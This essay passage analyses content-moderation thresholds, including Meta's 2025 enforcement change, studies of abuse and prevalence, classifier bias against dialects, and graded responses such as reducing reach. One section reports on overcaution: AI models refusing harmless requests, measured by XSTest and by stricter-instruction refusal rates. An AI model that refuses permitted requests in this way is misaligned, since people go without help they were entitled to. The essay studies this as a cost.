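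If a missed harm is as bad as a wrong removal, the best line is the median of the raters' thresholds, which is 5. If a missed harm is three times as bad, the best line is the 25% quantile, which is 4. If it is nine times as bad, the best line is the 10% quantile, which in a panel this small is the strictest rater's threshold.

If both directions count equally and the penalty grows with the square of the gap, the total is lowest at the mean threshold of 5.2 rather than at the median. One gap of 4 units then counts as much as sixteen gaps of 1 unit. The choice between the median and the mean therefore depends partly on how much worse it is to be far from one person's threshold than slightly off for several people. Both totals also assume that a unit of severity matters equally to every rater.

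If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, both formulas give 0.1, so they are easy to confuse. In the first, 0.1 is a probability of harm, and better evidence about a post can settle whether it falls above or below that threshold. In the second, 0.1 is a share of people, and asking more raters only makes the estimate of that quantile more precise.

A platform can also count concern about wrong removals twice. A rater may report a higher threshold because of this concern, and the platform may then increase b for the same reason. To avoid this, it could ask raters where they would draw the line if they were certain what every post meant.

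### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to accept more missed harms in return for fewer wrong removals. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), its automated systems would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and it would rely more on users to report milder ones. Meta also raised the confidence required to remove a post, which amounts to a higher cut-off on p.

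Meta changed its rules at the same time, which moved the line between allowed and prohibited speech regardless of the systems' confidence. Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* lists kinds of speech that became allowed on January 7, such as describing women as household objects or property.

Meta estimated that 10% to 20% of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

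Much of this reduction may have come from removing less content. Automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). If the error rate stays the same, halving removals also halves the number of mistakes. SMEX, a digital rights organization, objects that a platform will make fewer mistakes if it looks for fewer violations, without being any safer.

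The error rate seems to have improved less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says about one removal in ten worldwide was wrong, at the low end of the estimate for December 2024. The company counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. By mid-2026 the error rate was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

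Meta could have an error rate of 10% and still act when p is below 0.9. Suppose nine-tenths of a platform's removals are certain violations and the rest each have a 50% chance of being violations. Only 5% of its removals would be wrong, even though its cut-off is 0.5.

Meta's figures also can't measure whether it draws the line in the right place. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers check a sample of removed posts against the company's own rules, sometimes in pairs with a third person to break ties. When Meta narrows its rules, leaving up a post that the old rules banned no longer counts as a miss, and removing it counts as a mistake.

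### How much harmful content people saw

Meta measures missed harm by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. For most kinds of content, prevalence barely changed after January 2025. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

Violent and graphic content rose more. Its share of Facebook views roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025 and 0.20–0.21% by mid-2026. Meta attributed some of the early increase to its work on reducing mistakes, and later increases to world events and changes in how reviewers label samples. The published figures don't show how much of the increase came from the new policy.

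Outside studies found much larger increases in abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content, so the last two columns of the table adjust for the number of comments. The table uses the counts that Ynetnews reports.

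| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 100,000 before | Per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

The number of threats quadrupled, but their share of comments rose by only about two-thirds, and the share of bullying didn't change. The classification was about 79% accurate, so even the adjusted figures are uncertain. According to AFP's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025. That may be true of the whole platform even if politicians received far more abuse.

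The share of posts that are harmful is the better measure of how well a platform filters what people post, but the count matters more for estimating the harm to the people targeted. If a politician receives four times as many death threats, an increase in friendly comments doesn't make them safer.

The same problem affects the ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook Directed at Jewish Members* (2025). The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, found that antisemitic comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30. But total comments on those pages rose eightfold, so the antisemitic share did not grow. The increase also began on February 4, four weeks after the rules changed, which suggests that greater exposure for political pages caused much of it.

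Reports from users seem to be a weak substitute for automatic detection. They rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million in the six months after the change, according to Ynetnews. In early 2026, ADL researchers used Instagram's ordinary reporting system to report 253 accounts and posts that they considered violations (Jewish Insider, 2026). Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. The problem may be older than the new policy, since an ADL test in 2024 found that Meta acted on none of the antisemitic content that ordinary users reported.

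### Better detection and human review

Moving a cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while better judgments can reduce both. Tonneau and colleagues studied this trade-off on Twitter before its sale in late 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, and the researchers tested automatic classifiers on them. No cut-off caught most hate without also removing many harmless tweets.

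About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the classifiers scored highest. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, a platform that automatically removed that top 3.2% would remove about 21 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one. Removing them all would be worthwhile only if missing a hateful tweet did more than about 21 times as much harm as wrongly removing a non-hateful one.

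Human reviewers could check the highest-scoring tweets instead. In a simulation, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that hiring enough moderators to prevent 80% of engagement with hateful English-language tweets would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's yearly revenue. The moderators Twitter reportedly had would have prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages.

Twitter's removals did not follow severity closely. Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Violent hate was no more likely to be gone than other hate, though the sample contained too few violent tweets to rule out a modest difference. Twitter removed so little hate that it was far from applying any threshold its rules or raters might suggest.

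Meta is replacing many human reviewers with language models, which had taken over about half of review requests by June 2026, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta reports that the models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. If so, they are more accurate rather than just using a different cut-off, though they could still do worse for some groups, which an average would not show.

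### Who bears wrong removals

The formulas use a single c_wrong, but wrong removals affect some groups more than others. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by other people. The bias came partly from the raters, who were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English.

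Because that information changed the annotators' answers, many of the extra flags probably reflected missing knowledge about the dialect. A platform that treated those flags as evidence of a stricter standard would base its line on a mistake. If the same score means a lower probability of harm for one dialect, using the same cut-off for all dialects also removes that dialect's speakers on weaker evidence.

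People who talk about abuse face a similar risk. Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers mistook tweets that quoted hateful language for hate. Someone who was insulted can therefore also have their post removed if they quote the insult to report it.

The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested did especially poorly in non-European languages, so speakers of those languages would face more wrong removals and more missed harms. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down acceptable posts. Meta disputes that its moderation is failing, and the employees' accounts don't show how often these mistakes happen.

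The damage a wrong removal does also depends on when it happens. Wallace reports that on October 17, 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta later said that its automated protections had acted wrongly, but restoring the account couldn't bring back the audience it would have had that afternoon. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign had accused Meta of restricting its posts. Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. In effect, it assigned those accounts a higher c_wrong than it assigns ordinary users.

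### AI models that refuse harmless requests

When an AI model refuses a harmless request, the person who asked goes without help. XSTest, which Röttger and others published in 2023, measures such refusals with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A model that refuses these prompts has misjudged the harm because of their wording.

Other refusals come from where a model draws the line. Gupta and Tanwisuth moved that line by changing the instructions. The average criteria they measured (0.30 and 0.55) imply the following rates for a model with a sensitivity of 2.4.

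| Instructions stress | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 82% | 6.7% |
| Answering | 74% | 4.0% |

Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how rare unsafe requests are. If 1% of 10,000 requests are unsafe, it stops about 7 more unsafe requests but also refuses about 265 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 36 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If half the requests were unsafe, the stricter setting would be worthwhile even if both mistakes were equally bad.

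### Several responses in place of one

Besides removing a post or leaving it alone, a platform can add a warning label or reduce the post's reach, for example by leaving it out of people's feeds. Each response then has its own cut-off.

Suppose a missed harm counts as a loss of 4 and a wrong removal as a loss of 1. If the only choices are to remove a post or leave it alone, removal is better when the probability that the post is harmful, p, exceeds 0.2. Now suppose moderators can also reduce a post's reach, which counts as a loss of 0.2 if the post is harmless and prevents 60% of the harm if it is harmful. Reducing reach is then better than doing nothing when p exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 2.4), or about 0.08. Removal is better than reducing reach when p exceeds 0.8/(0.8 + 1.6), or about 0.33.

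| Probability of harm | With removal only | With reduced reach as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | leave | leave |
| 0.08 to 0.2 | leave | reduce reach |
| 0.2 to 0.33 | remove | reduce reach |
| Above 0.33 | remove | remove |

Reducing a post's reach, the milder response, makes mistakes about doubtful posts less serious. When the probability that a post is harmful is 0.2, removing it and leaving it alone each have an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 0.48 for reducing its reach. But with this option, the platform also acts on posts with probabilities between 0.08 and 0.2, most of which are harmless.

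Reducing reach can limit exposure well. The Nextdoor filter that cut views of offensive posts by 95% hid posts scoring at least 0.70 on Perspective from people's feeds. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports no significant change in how often people visited, how much they posted or how much offensive content they wrote. It also cites a Facebook study in which removing comments and notifying their authors made people less likely to post similar ones, while hiding comments did not.

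Platforms usually reduce reach without telling the author, who then has no reason to appeal. Wrongly reducing a post's reach may do less damage than wrongly removing it, but the platform is also less likely to discover the mistake.

Graded responses make each disagreement between raters with different values matter less, but they create more disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether to remove a petty insult might both accept a warning label, but others who agree about removal might disagree about the label. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, people in different countries agreed least about harms of middling severity, where the cut-offs for milder responses may fall.

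Graded responses also depend on being able to rank harms by severity. In *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used interviews and card-sorting exercises with 52 participants to study how people rank harms. They identified four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect severity, including intent, scale, urgency and the vulnerability of the person harmed.

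The dimensions help explain why two people might choose different responses to the same post. A home address posted to a small group is urgent but limited in scale, while a demeaning joke seen by millions is large in scale but not urgent. A rater who gives more weight to urgency would remove the address first, and one who gives more weight to scale might start with the joke. Because they order the posts differently, adding more cut-offs to a single severity scale wouldn't settle their disagreement.

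The framework is also hard to turn into rules for moderators. *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024) criticizes it for basing harm on users' perceptions instead of observable features of the content. A moderator who sees only the post often can't tell how vulnerable its target is.

A middle grade can hide disagreement. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), annotators rated harmful videos as low, medium or high in severity, and used "medium" when interpretations were mixed. A video that some people consider harmless and others consider dangerous could get the same grade as one that everyone considers moderately harmful. A platform that bases its response on the grade would reduce the reach of both, although the first may need investigation and the second only a decision about how much harm to tolerate.
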